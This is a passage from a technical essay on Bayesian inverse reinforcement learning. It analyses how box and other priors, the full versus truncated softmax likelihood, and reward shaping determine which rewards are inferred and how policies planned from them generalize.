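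Lazzati and Metelli face the same problem without a box. They derive a closed form for the average reward when a softmax expert takes every action with nonzero probability. Each action's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most common action. In the example with 80 choices out of 100, this is 0 for a and -ln 4 for b, which agrees with the posterior above up to an overall shift and scale. The logarithm diverges for an action the expert never takes, so their algorithm replaces any observed frequency below a user-chosen threshold with the threshold itself. At a threshold of 0.01, an action the expert has never taken gets a reward of -4.6, however long the expert has avoided it. The threshold limits the difference in reward, as αR_max does under the box prior, where αR_max = 2.3 gives the same limit.

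### Why density does not fall towards a face

The pull towards the corner extends to larger processes. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every Q* value by c. For an observed pair (s, a), let Δ(a') = Q*(s, a) - Q*(s, a') be the lead of the demonstrated action over the alternative a'. The softmax probability of the pair is then

1 / Σ_a' exp(-αcΔ(a'))

If the demonstrated action is optimal under R, every Δ(a') is zero or positive. As c grows, each term in the sum stays at one or falls, so the action's probability never decreases. If the demonstrated actions are optimal in all k pairs, the likelihood of the whole data set never decreases either. The box prior is constant inside the box, so the posterior density does not decrease along the ray from the zero reward through R until the ray leaves the box through a face.

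When every demonstrated action is optimal under R, the density stays level as the scale c increases only if all actions tie in every demonstrated state. Constant rewards produce such ties, and Choi and Kim point out in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these rewards always satisfy the conditions for the expert's policy to be optimal. Otherwise, the density rises strictly with c. A MAP reward that makes every demonstrated action optimal, and under which some alternative is worse, must therefore lie on a face of the box. If even one demonstrated action is suboptimal under R, its lead over the best alternative is negative and the corresponding term grows with c, so the density eventually falls.

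Choi and Kim's experiments offer some indirect evidence of large MAP rewards. They divided gridworlds into regions, drew a reward weight for each region from a Gaussian with variance 0.1, and limited the weights to between -1 and 1. With 36 weights, the softmax likelihood and a uniform prior, the MAP estimate was on average a distance of 4.45 from the true weights, and the posterior mean 3.27. With 144 weights, the distances were 8.46 and 5.67. Setting all 36 weights to zero would give a distance of about 1.9, and setting them to plus or minus 1 with the right signs would give about 4.6. A MAP estimate this much worse than guessing zero everywhere is what one would expect if many weights had grown towards their limits, though one cannot tell from the distances alone where the estimated weights lay.

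### How much of the pull is volume

Rewards can turn up near a face of the box because the posterior density is high there, or because most of a high-dimensional box's volume is close to some face, whatever the data. These two effects are easy to confuse, but they are clearly distinguishable when the expert is optimal.

For an optimal expert the likelihood is flat: each reward either makes the demonstrated actions optimal or does not. The rewards that do form a cone, meaning that if R belongs to the set, so does cR for every positive c. Let M be the largest absolute entry of the reward. The part of the cone with M ≤ cR_max is a copy of the part inside the whole box, shrunk by the factor c in each of n dimensions. Its share of the volume is therefore

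P(M ≤ cR_max | O) = c^n

which is also the prior probability. Demonstrations from an optimal expert thus leave the distribution of the largest absolute reward exactly as it was. When a sampler for this model returns rewards with some entry close to R_max, volume accounts for all of it.

Under a softmax likelihood, density also pulls the posterior towards the boundary of the box. In the two-action process, M has a prior mean of 0.67R_max. After 100 identical choices, its mean barely rises, to 0.68R_max, if αR_max = 100, where the likelihood is almost a step function, but it reaches 0.96R_max if αR_max = 1. With a hundred reward entries, the prior mean of M is already 0.99R_max, so the effect of density has to be checked in individual entries instead.

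An individual reward can also average close to a wall of the box because more of the allowed region's volume lies there. Suppose the single state has A actions and an optimal expert always takes a. Under the posterior, r_a is then the largest of A uniform draws, with mean R_max(A - 1)/(A + 1), and the other rewards average -R_max/(A + 1). With ten actions, these means are 0.82R_max and -0.09R_max, even though the posterior density is flat over the allowed region. More demonstrations of a do not change these means.

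In processes with several states, the posterior may concentrate along an edge of the box rather than at a corner. Suppose a starting state has reward r₀, and from it action a leads permanently to state 1 and action b leads permanently to state 2. The expert collects r₀ whichever action it takes, so r₀ cancels from the likelihood and its posterior stays uniform over the whole interval. If a softmax expert chooses a in all of a very large number of runs, the posterior concentrates near r₁ = R_max and r₂ = -R_max. These two values define an edge of the three-dimensional box, and the posterior spreads evenly along it. In general, the posterior concentrates only in the reward entries that affect the demonstrated choices.

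In that process, a longer horizon also slows the approach. For γ = 0.9, the two actions' values differ by nine times the difference in rewards, so the formulas for the one-state process apply with 9α in place of α. With αR_max = 1, reaching a mean gap of a tenth of R_max takes about 150 million runs, compared with 170 observations when the choice affects only one step. Where actions have lasting consequences, even modest values of αR_max leave the posterior close to the prior restricted to the side the expert prefers.

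### The normalizer missing from the 2007 posterior

So far every result uses the full softmax, including the sum over actions in its denominator. Ramachandran and Amir write the posterior as

P(R | O) = (1/Z') exp(α Σ_i Q*(s_i, a_i)) P(R)

and call Z' a normalizing constant. They add that the constant is hard to compute but harmless, because their samplers need only the ratio of the densities at two points. This would be right if Z' were the same at both points, but it includes the softmax denominator, which varies with the reward. Their proof that PolicyWalk mixes quickly discards the denominator too: it works with the logarithm of the density and sets this equal to α Σ_i Q*(s_i, a_i).

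Taken literally, this short form gives a very different posterior. Raising any state's reward cannot lower any Q* value, so it cannot lower the short form either. The short form reaches its maximum when every state has reward R_max, which makes every Q* value R_max/(1 - γ). If the expert's choices can lead to every state, this is the only maximum. The most probable reward is then R_max in every state, whatever the expert did, and a softmax expert with that reward would choose at random.

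The derivative of the log-likelihood shows what went missing. Let N_j(s, a) be the expected discounted number of visits to state j after taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. Wherever the optimal policy is unique, the derivative of the full log-likelihood with respect to the reward of state j is

α Σ_i [ N_j(s_i, a_i) - Σ_a' P(a' | s_i, R) N_j(s_i, a') ]

The first term counts the visits that follow the demonstrated action. The second is the average number the model predicts without conditioning on that action. A state's reward goes up if the demonstrated actions lead there more often than the model predicts, and down if they lead there less often. The short form keeps only the first term, which is never negative, so it raises the reward of every state the expert might visit.

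In the two-state process, adding 0.5 to both rewards raises every Q* value by 5. The full softmax leaves the density unchanged under this shift, but with α = 1 and 20 demonstrations, the short form wrongly multiplies it by exp(100), or about 3 × 10^43.

The one-state process reveals a more troubling consequence. Suppose the expert chose a in a fraction f of the observations and b in the rest. Under the short form, both rewards crowd towards R_max as k grows. Near that corner, if a is the better action, the density falls away at rate αk_b as r_b drops below r_a. If b is the better action, it falls away at rate αk_a as r_a drops below r_b. The volumes under the two pieces are in the ratio 1/k_b to 1/k_a, so for large k

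P(r_a > r_b | O) = k_a/(k_a + k_b) = f

If the expert chooses a four times out of five, the short form assigns a probability of only 0.8 to a being better, however many demonstrations there are. The estimated difference between a and b also shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, which makes the estimate worse. With α = 1 and R_max = 1, 80 choices of a and 20 of b give an average difference of about 0.05 over the part of the posterior where a is better, although the true difference is 1.39.

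If the expert always chooses a, the short form of the likelihood pushes r_a to the upper bound of the box but leaves r_b uniform below it, with an average near zero. This happens because, in the region where a is better, the value of a is r_a/(1 - γ), which does not depend on r_b. The full softmax would push r_b down as strongly as it pushes r_a up.

### The pull on a typical entry

In a process with many states, one can calculate how strongly the short form pulls on each entry while the optimal policy stays fixed. The values are then linear in the rewards, and the exponent becomes α Σ_j w_j R(j), where w_j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j, added up over the k demonstrations. Each reward follows an exponential density that rises towards R_max at rate αw_j and stops at the walls. Its mean is

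R_max [ coth(αw_jR_max) - 1/(αw_jR_max) ]

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. The region in which a given policy is optimal cuts off parts of the box, so this is an approximation to the full distribution of each entry. It gives a good idea of the scale.

Each demonstration contributes 1/(1 - γ) discounted visits, so 20 demonstrations with γ = 0.9 contribute 200, or 12.5 per state if the expert's visits are spread evenly over 16 states. For α = 1 and R_max = 1, each state's posterior mean reward is then 1 - 1/12.5 = 0.92. A state with 50 discounted visits would have a mean of 0.98, and a state with one would have a mean of 0.31. Lowering α to 0.1 reduces the mean in the even case to 0.38. With α = 1, the average reward level would thus appear high and quite precisely known, even though the demonstrations cannot determine it.

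The differences between these means still contain some information about the expert. Rewards are often higher in states the expert is likely to visit, so a policy planned from the means would tend to head for those states. Good performance therefore does not prove that the policy's designer used the full softmax.

Choi and Kim prove that Q* is a convex function of the reward. The logarithm of the short form is a sum of convex functions, so it attains its maximum over the box at a corner. The full log-likelihood subtracts the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is also convex. The difference between two convex functions can have its maximum anywhere in the box, so the posterior under the full softmax can settle in the interior when the expert mixes actions.

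The short form is hard to defend even in generalised Bayesian inference, where a loss function replaces the negative log-likelihood and a learning rate sets how quickly the data outweigh the prior. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, write the posterior as the prior times the exponential of minus the learning rate times the loss. The short form fits this template, with α as the learning rate and the negative sum of the demonstrated Q* values as the loss. But the loss should measure how badly a parameter fits the data, and adding a positive constant to every reward reduces this one without improving the fit.

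### Which version later work uses

Much of the later literature states the full softmax. Choi and Kim attribute it to the 2007 method and write out its denominator. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) also state it in full in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and combine it with a uniform prior and rewards bounded by R_max, as in the calculations above. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also pairs a softmax over actions with a uniform prior.

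Two papers leave out only factors that don't depend on the reward, so the ratio of two posterior densities is correct in both. Bajgar and colleagues drop the environment's transition probabilities and the overall probability of the data, but keep the sum over actions inside the likelihood. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) drops only the transition term and keeps the product of the softmax denominators, one for each observed pair.

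Some later papers still use the short form. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the posterior as (1/Z) exp(αE) times the prior, where E is the sum of the demonstrated values, and Kusari (2019) does much the same in *CWAE-IRL*. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that the probability of a state-action pair is proportional to exp(αQ*), which is correct when comparing actions in one state but not when comparing rewards. The paper also warns that likelihoods built on Q* "may result in irrational posterior updates", and a shift of the posterior towards a constant reward would be one. Someone implementing the method from any of these formulas alone could easily write a sampler that drifts to the upper faces of the box, and might mistake the drift for a property of the data.

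### What the original experiments can reveal

It is unclear which version produced the 2007 results. Ramachandran and Amir report using PolicyWalk to sample their posterior with a uniform prior, and they cite the short form of the equation, but their code may still have included the denominator. PolicyWalk computes the values of all actions in all states at every step, so the sum in the denominator would have added almost no computation. They do not report the value of α or the number of demonstrations, either of which would help determine which version they used.

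Their main comparison measured how far the learned rewards were from the true ones and how much value the learned policies lost. The Bayesian method did better than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell on both measures. The policy result is compatible with either version, for the reason given above. The reward result shows only that the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's were.

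Ramachandran and Amir address the question more directly with two scatter plots, made for a process with 16 states and one expert trajectory. Each plots the rewards of the same two arbitrarily chosen states, with both axes running from -1 to 1. One plot shows samples from the computed posterior. The other shows what they call the true distribution. To obtain it, they generated reward functions, found the expert's trajectory under each, and kept those that produced the observed trajectory. They judged the two distributions to be very close.

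If the two clouds are as close as reported, a strong upward pull is unlikely. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the expert's trajectory, so the second procedure has no built-in preference for high rewards. With visits spread evenly over the 16 states, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the short form would keep the mean reward below 0.1 only if αk were less than about 0.5, which would require a very short trajectory or an expert whom the model treats as close to random. The plots therefore somewhat favour the full softmax, but they cover only two states of a single process and were compared by eye. If the expert seldom visited those two states, they would show little upward pull under either version.

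## Which of several equivalent rewards the box favours

Only the prior distinguishes between rewards that produce the same behaviour, and the box prior is constant inside the box. Which of these rewards it favours therefore depends on the shape of the slice, the part of their equivalence class that lies inside the box.

### When a state-only reward can absorb shaping

Ramachandran and Amir put rewards on states alone, which rules out most potential shaping. Averaged over the next state, shaping with a potential Φ turns R(s) into

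R(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') Φ(s') - Φ(s)

The result depends only on the state if the expected next potential, the sum in the middle, is the same for every action in s. A constant potential meets this condition and adds the same number to every reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant shift exactly when only constant potentials meet this condition. They study an entropy-regularized expert, who maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The same condition applies to the softmax expert, whose equivalence classes also consist of shaped rewards.

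In a deterministic process, the condition is easy to check. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to each of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. If all states are linked, only constant potentials qualify. This is the case in the two-state process with "stay" and "move", since each state can lead to both.

In other processes, the rewards can vary in more ways without changing behaviour. In the process whose starting state leads permanently to state 1 or state 2, the starting reward r₀ can also vary freely, so the class of equivalent rewards has two dimensions instead of one. Cao and colleagues also describe processes with two groups of states, where every step leads from one group to the other. Adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the other leaves behaviour unchanged, because the discounted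 loss one step later, γ × c/γ, cancels each gain of c.

### The slice along a constant shift

Suppose now that constant shifts are the only freedom. Let h be the highest entry of a reward and l the lowest. After adding c to every entry, the reward lies in the box if h + c ≤ R_max and l + c ≥ -R_max, which means

-R_max - l ≤ c ≤ R_max - h

The length of this interval is

(R_max - h) - (-R_max - l) = 2R_max - (h - l)

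or the side of the box minus the span. A class whose span exceeds 2R_max misses the box altogether. The midpoint of the interval is c = -(h + l)/2, where the highest reward becomes (h - l)/2 and the lowest becomes -(h - l)/2. The two extremes are then equal and opposite, so their average, the midrange, is zero.

The length determines how much prior weight a class receives. To see this, describe a reward by its first entry and the n - 1 differences between the other entries and the first. This change of variables preserves volume. Integrating the box density over the first entry gives the density of the differences:

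(2R_max - span) / (2R_max)^n

With two entries, this is the triangular density of d. With more entries, a class with span 0.5R_max still has three times the density of one with span 1.5R_max.

This may seem to contradict the earlier result that a reward drawn from a large box almost always has a span close to 2R_max. The explanation is that many more classes have a large span than a small one. The classes of span w fill a region whose size grows like w^(n-2), which makes the density of the span itself

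n(n - 1) w^(n-2) (2R_max - w) / (2R_max)^n

For n = 100 it peaks at 1.98R_max. The threefold preference between two classes matters only when both explain the demonstrations about equally well. The factor stays at three however many demonstrations arrive, so data that distinguish the classes soon outweigh it.

### Why the average reward has a midrange of zero

The posterior is uniform along the slice, so the average member of a class is the slice's midpoint, which has a midrange of zero. This is true of every class, so the posterior mean of the midrange is zero whatever the expert did. The result also holds for an optimal expert, because constant shifts don't change optimal behaviour either.

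The posterior mean can have a different midrange because it averages over many classes, and the entry with the lowest reward can vary between them. In the one-state process with ten actions, where an optimal expert always takes a, the posterior mean reward is 0.82R_max for a and -0.09R_max for each alternative, so its midrange is 0.36R_max. Across samples, the highest reward averages 0.82R_max and the lowest averages -0.82R_max, but the action with the lowest reward varies from sample to sample.

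Two of the n entries thus set the level of all the others. For example, if 99 of 100 states have the same reward and the remaining state is a goal worth 1 more, the average member of the class gives the goal 0.5 and every other state -0.5. If the remaining state is instead a hazard worth 1 less, it gets -0.5 and the others get 0.5, so a single state determines whether the other 99 have positive or negative rewards.

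Raising R_max increases the apparent uncertainty without moving the midpoint. Along a slice of length L, every reward has a standard deviation of L/√12. For a class of span 3, that is 0.87 with R_max = 3 and 4.9 with R_max = 10, even if the demonstrations have fixed all the differences exactly. Someone who plots the posterior of each reward separately would see broad distributions and might conclude that the expert had revealed little.

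### Comparison with a published example

Lazzati and Metelli prove in their Proposition 3.2 that the box gives different stochastic policies slices of different sizes. Their example has one state and two actions that both lead back to it, with α = 1 and R_max = 1. If the expert chooses the first action with probability p, the rewards must satisfy

r₁ = r₂ + ln(p/(1 - p))

For p = 1/2, the rewards are equal, so the span is zero and the length formula gives 2. For p = 1/3, the span is ln 2 and the length is 2 - ln 2, or about 1.31. Lazzati and Metelli report these two sizes, measured along r₂. Measuring along the diagonal line instead would multiply both lengths by √2 and leave their ratio unchanged.

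The example shows that slice lengths differ, but it does not settle which policies the box makes more probable. Each exact value of p has probability zero, so a comparison needs a density, and the density depends on the scale. Slice length gives the density per unit of reward difference. To get the density per unit of p, one divides by p(1 - p), since a small change in p near 0 or 1 requires a large change in the difference:

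f(p) = (2αR_max - |ln(p/(1 - p))|) / (4α²R_max² p(1 - p))

With αR_max = 1, this density is still higher at even mixing (2.0 at p = 1/2) than at p = 1/3 (1.5), but by less than the slice lengths suggest. With αR_max = 3, it is 0.67 at p = 1/2 and 1.17 at p = 0.9, so an expert with p near 0.9 is more probable a priori than one with p near 1/2, even though the slice at 0.9 is shorter.

### Four representatives of one class

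An action's advantage is its Q* value minus the best Q* value in the same state, so it is zero for the best action and negative for every other action. Suppose an expert with α = 1 faces one state and three actions, all of which lead back to it, and chooses them with probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Dividing each probability by the largest and taking the logarithm gives advantages of 0, -1 and -3. The equivalence class consists of the rewards (c, c - 1, c - 3) for every number c. The table compares four ways of picking one member.

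| Rule | What it sets to zero | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average under the box prior | Midrange | 1.5, 0.5, -1.5 |
| Average under a Gaussian prior | Mean | 1.33, 0.33, -1.67 |
| Mode under a Laplace prior | Median | 1, 0, -2 |
| Optimal value of zero | Highest reward | 0, -1, -3 |

The box result follows from the midpoint formula. The middle action's advantage could be anything between 0 and -3 without changing c.

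A Gaussian prior centred on zero has a log-density proportional to minus the sum of squares, c² + (c - 1)² + (c - 3)². The sum is smallest when c is 4/3, the average of 0, 1 and 3, so all three actions affect the level equally. The density along the class is also Gaussian, so its mean and mode are the same.

A Laplace prior replaces the squares with absolute values. The sum |c| + |c - 1| + |c - 3| is smallest at the median, c = 1, which sets the middle reward to zero. The average value of c under this prior is a little higher, because 3 is farther from the median than 0 is. With a density proportional to exp(-|r|) for each reward, the average is 1.16.

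The last rule comes from the value function instead of a prior on rewards. With one state, the optimal value is the highest reward divided by 1 - γ, so it is zero when the highest reward is zero. Lazzati and Metelli derive this representative as the average under a prior that bounds values and advantages instead of rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar representative, the logarithm of the policy, which here is (-0.35, -1.35, -3.35). It gives an entropy-regularized expert an optimal value of zero and makes fitting a reward equivalent to fitting the choice probabilities directly. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods implicitly treat the value function as constant, which is equivalent to assuming that the expert is myopic.

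The box prior gives this table an average but no unique mode. With R_max = 3, the slice runs from (0, -1, -3) to (3, 2, 0), and the posterior density is the same at every point on it. The MAP reward that a search returns therefore depends on how the search runs. Gradient ascent, for example, ends at (1.33, 0.33, -1.67) if it starts with all rewards at zero and does not reach the boundary of the box. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the likelihood, so the gradient's entries sum to zero, and so do the rewards throughout the search. This endpoint is the same representative that a Gaussian prior selects.

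The density of Ramachandran and Amir's Beta prior goes to infinity at both ends of the permitted range, so a slice has two peaks, one where the lowest reward reaches the lower bound and one where the highest reaches the upper bound.

### Rewards on state-action pairs

Rewards on state-action pairs can absorb any potential. Lazzati and Metelli show in their Proposition B.3 that such a reward produces a given softmax policy π exactly when some function V of states satisfies

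r(s, a) = V(s) - γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') V(s') + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) = (1/α) ln(π(a | s) / max_a' π(a' | s)) is the advantage. The function V is then the optimal value function of that reward. The policy fixes the advantages and leaves V free. In a process with ten states and four actions, it determines 30 combinations of the 40 rewards and leaves ten undetermined.

For each state-action pair, the box requires the right-hand side to lie between -R_max and R_max. These conditions are linear in V, so they confine V to a polytope, a region with flat sides. The reward is also linear in V, so within each class the posterior is uniform over the polytope.

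The two-state process with "stay" and "move" has a polytope small enough to draw. Take γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and an expert who chooses at random, so that all advantages are zero. Write v for the average of V(1) and V(2), and x for V(1) - V(2). The four rewards are

- staying in state 1: 0.1V(1)
- staying in state 2: 0.1V(2)
- moving from state 1: V(1) - 0.9V(2) = 0.1v + 0.95x
- moving from state 2: V(2) - 0.9V(1) = 0.1v - 0.95x

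The rewards for moving are both within the box if

0.1|v| + 0.95|x| ≤ 1

and the rewards for staying are then within it as well. The allowed region is a long, thin diamond. If the two values are equal, they can rise together to 10 or fall together to -10. If their average is zero, they can differ by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. At an average of 5, the largest possible difference is only 0.53. Over the whole diamond, the average size of v is 3.3 and the average size of x is 0.35.

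The diamond is thin because a potential that varies between connected states makes it rewarding to move in one direction and costly to move back. The box caps both rewards. For any two states with an action leading each way and zero advantages, subtracting one reward for moving from the other gives

(1 + γ) |V(s) - V(s')| ≤ 2R_max

The permitted difference is therefore never more than 2R_max, while the common level can reach R_max/(1 - γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. States further apart can differ more, since each extra two-way connection allows a further difference of the same size. If V(1) and V(2) could vary independently between -10 and 10, they would fill a square of area 400, but the diamond of permitted values has an area of only 21, about a twentieth as large. The box prior favours potentials that are nearly constant across neighbouring states, even though nothing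 in the demonstrations supports this.

### The average member for an expert with a preference

The same process shows what happens when the expert prefers one state. With state rewards of 0 and 1, the wrong action has an advantage of -0.9 in either state. Let p be the reward for moving from state 1 and q the reward for moving from state 2. The formula for r gives

p = V(1) - 0.9V(2) and q = V(2) - 0.9V(1) - 0.9

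Solving for V and substituting the solution gives the other two rewards:

- staying in state 1: (p + 0.9q - 0.9)/1.9
- staying in state 2: (0.9p + q + 0.9)/1.9

The box confines p and q to a square with sides of length 2. Staying in state 1 must earn at least -1, which removes the corner where p + 0.9q < -1. Staying in state 2 must earn at most 1, which removes the corner where 0.9p + q > 1. Each removed triangle has an area of 0.45, leaving 3.1 of the original 4. The class therefore has 78% of the prior density of a class with almost no preference, so the penalty on large spans also applies to state-action rewards. The triangles are nearly symmetric about the origin, so the averages of p and q are 0.005 and -0.005.

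| Representative | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only, midrange zero | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the state-action slice | -0.47 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Optimal value of zero | -0.9 | 0 | 0 | -0.9 |

All three rows produce the same softmax policy in this process, but the difference in value between the two states is 1 in the first row, 0.47 in the second and zero in the third. Moving from a state-only box to a state-action box therefore roughly halves the estimated difference and makes up for it with rewards for particular actions.

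### When the choice of representative matters

In the process where the expert acted, any representative leads to the same behaviour. The choice becomes important when the process changes.

Suppose someone later swaps the controls, so that "stay" moves the agent and "move" keeps it in place. With the state-only reward, the agent learns to press "stay" in state 1 and "move" in state 2, so it still settles in state 2. With the average of the state-action slice, pressing "stay" in state 2 earns 0.47 and takes the agent to state 1. Returning to state 2 would give an immediate reward of −0.47, and leaving again would recover only 0.9 × 0.47. Pressing "move" in state 1 gives a reward of 0, so the agent settles there. The representative with an optimal value of zero also makes the agent settle in state 1, although the expert always ended up in state 2.

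Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this happens. Shaping is safe in any environment if the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. A state-action reward cannot depend on that state, so its shaping term is based on where the action led during training. If the action later leads elsewhere, the term no longer cancels. They call a reward made of advantages "heavily *entangled*" with the training process, and report cases where it made the agent imitate the expert's actions and fail at the task after the environment changed. Lazzati and Metelli observed similar imitation in a ten-by-ten grid with the arrow controls reversed, where planning with their average rewards largely reproduced the expert's key presses.

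Copying the key presses is a failure if the expert valued reaching state 2, but it is correct if the expert valued the actions themselves, as a musician might. Demonstrations from a single process cannot distinguish these cases. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows more generally that, for state-action rewards, one needs to know the reward up to a constant to generalize to new environments, and that knowing it up to potential shaping is not enough.

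Restricting rewards to states solves the problem by assumption. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the process meets a condition on how its states are connected, a state-only reward that explains the expert remains correct under any dynamics. Cao and colleagues point out that this condition is imprecise about the role of actions and, on some readings, too weak. Their own condition, on expected next potentials, is necessary and sufficient.

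More varied demonstrations can also shrink the class. Cao and colleagues show that the policies of two experts with the same reward, acting under different discount factors or sufficiently different dynamics, can determine a state-action reward up to a constant. The two-state process shows how. Suppose one expert has γ = 0.9 and the other has γ = 0.5. If shaping the reward leaves both policies unchanged, the same change in reward must come from a potential w for the first expert and a potential u for the second. The actions that stay in place require 0.1w = 0.5u in each state, so u = 0.2w. Moving from state 1 requires

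w(1) - 0.9w(2) = u(1) - 0.5u(2) = 0.2w(1) - 0.1w(2)

which gives w(1) = w(2). Only constant shifts survive, and the diamond shrinks to a line. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that, for two experts who differ only in their discount factors, the requirement is the same as for identifying a state-only reward from one expert.

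### Episodes that can end

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 - γ) to the value of every policy if the process continues forever, so the ranking of policies stays the same under any dynamics. If an episode can end and the agent receives nothing afterwards, only policies that keep going continue to collect the extra c. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, includes two tasks that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is 1 in one task and -1 in the other, so an algorithm that learns rewards of the wrong sign does the opposite of what the task requires. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two errors survival bias, which positive rewards encourage, and termination bias, which negative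 rewards encourage.

The zero midrange of the box average can cause either error. Take the 100 states with a single goal worth 1 more than the rest, and suppose that γ = 0.9 and the agent can remain at the goal once it arrives. The expert's process had no way to end an episode. Now give the agent the option of ending it at once, for a total of zero. Under the box average, ordinary states have a reward of -0.5 and the goal has 0.5. An agent d steps from the goal that heads straight there collects

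-0.5(1 - γ^d)/(1 - γ) + 0.5γ^d/(1 - γ) = 5(2γ^d - 1)

This total is negative for d = 7 or more, so the agent gives up if the goal is at least seven steps away. The Gaussian average gives ordinary states a reward of -0.01 and the goal 0.99, which makes the total 10(γ^d - 0.01), so the agent gives up only if the goal is at least 44 steps away. The Laplace mode gives ordinary states a reward of zero, so the agent never gives up. If the exceptional state is a hazard, the box average gives ordinary states a reward of 0.5, and the agent avoids ending the episode even when nothing is left to do.

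As a remedy, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) learns a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode instead of fixing it at zero. In the Bayesian model, that state would get its own entry in the box, and a constant shift would apply to it too. If the expert could also have ended the episode, the demonstrations would provide evidence about whether continuing was worthwhile. Fixing the final state's reward at zero during inference uses the same evidence differently. A constant shift then changes the predicted choices, so the demonstrations directly inform the level of the rewards. If the expert could never end an episode, neither approach provides this evidence, and the midpoint of the slice still determines when the agent gives up.

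## The posterior mean and the policy planned from it

A learner that has to act needs one policy, but the posterior contains many rewards with different optimal policies. Ramachandran and Amir average the rewards over the posterior and plan with the mean, and they prove that the resulting policy has the lowest expected loss. Choi and Kim give a five-state process in which the policy planned this way conflicts with the expert's, most clearly under a uniform prior.

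### Why planning with the mean minimizes expected loss

Fix a policy π and a starting state s. The value of π is then a weighted sum of the rewards,

V^π(s, R) = Σ_j w_j R(j)

where w_j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j. These weights depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on R, so averaging over the posterior gives

E[V^π(s, R)] = Σ_j w_j E[R(j)] = V^π(s, E[R])

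The loss of π at s is V*(s, R) - V^π(s, R), the value it gives up compared with the best policy for the true reward. Its posterior average is

E[V*(s, R)] - V^π(s, E[R])

The first term is the same for every policy, so minimizing the expected loss means maximizing V^π(s, E[R]). An optimal policy for the mean reward does this in all states at once. This is Theorem 3 of the 2007 paper, and it holds for any posterior, whatever the prior.

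Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem more broadly, claiming that the policy minimizes the expected p-norm of the vector of state losses for every p. This follows from the argument above for p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the losses, but the claim is false for p = ∞, where the norm is the largest loss. A counterexample has two unconnected states X and Y, each with actions a and b, and two equally likely rewards. Under the first reward, a loses 10 in either state and b loses nothing. Under the second, a loses nothing, while b loses 11 in X and 9 in Y. The policy planned from the mean reward takes a in X and b in Y, so its largest loss is 10 under the first reward and 9 under the second, an average of 9.5. Taking a in both states makes the largest loss 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, an average of 5. The problem does not arise if the objective is the expected loss from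 one starting state, or from a fixed distribution over starting states.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, for any weighting of the feasible rewards, planning from the weighted average reward gives the policy with the lowest average loss. By linearity, this also holds in a new environment and under a limit on expected cost.

### The five-state chain

Choi and Kim arrange five states in a row, s1 to s5, with γ = 0.9. Action a1 moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and a2 always leads to s1. The true rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which make a1 optimal in every state. The learner is given the optimal action for each state and the three middle rewards, which are zero. It infers R(s1) and R(s5), both restricted to lie between 0 and 1.

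Choi and Kim first use Gaussian priors centered on the true values, 0.1 and 1, with a variance of 1. The posterior mean falls outside the region where the expert's policy is optimal, and the policy planned from it takes a2 in s1. With a uniform prior, the policy planned from the posterior mean takes a2 in both s1 and s2. Planning from the MAP reward produces the expert's policy under both priors.

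A short calculation locates the boundary of the region, assuming that a blocked move at either end leaves the agent in place. In s1, a1 and a2 are equally good when V(s1) = V(s2). Write x for R(s1). The Bellman equation for s1 then gives V(s1) = 10x, and working along the chain gives 10x, 11.85x, 15.28x and 20.40x for the other four states. The equation for s5 is

0.46 V(s5) = R(s5) + 0.36 V(s4)

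so R(s5) = 3.88x. The expert's policy is therefore optimal when R(s1) is at most 0.258 times R(s5). The same method shows that a2 becomes better in s2 when the ratio exceeds 0.324, and in s3 when it exceeds 0.402. The true ratio is 0.1. On this assumption about the ends, the policies that Choi and Kim report imply a ratio between 0.258 and 0.324 for the Gaussian mean and between 0.324 and 0.402 for the uniform one.

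The limits of the box partly explain these errors. The true R(s5) lies exactly on the upper face, so any posterior spread pulls the posterior mean below it. The true R(s1) lies 0.1 above the lower face and 0.9 below the upper face, so spread tends to pull its posterior mean up. Both errors make returning to s1 look better than it is.

Truncation to the interval from 0 to 1 also shifts the means of the Gaussian priors. Choi and Kim remark that the prior mean equals the true reward, but this holds only before truncation. Afterwards, the Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 has a mean of 0.54, and the one centred on 0.1 has a mean of 0.47. The learner therefore starts with a ratio of 0.87 between the two means, at which a2 is optimal in every state, and the demonstrations have to move the estimate away from that ratio.

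If the true reward is the one Choi and Kim chose, the mistake reduces the agent's value in s1 by more than half. The value is 2.14 under the expert's policy but 1 for an agent that takes a2, because that agent stays in s1 forever and collects 0.1 per step.

### How both results can hold

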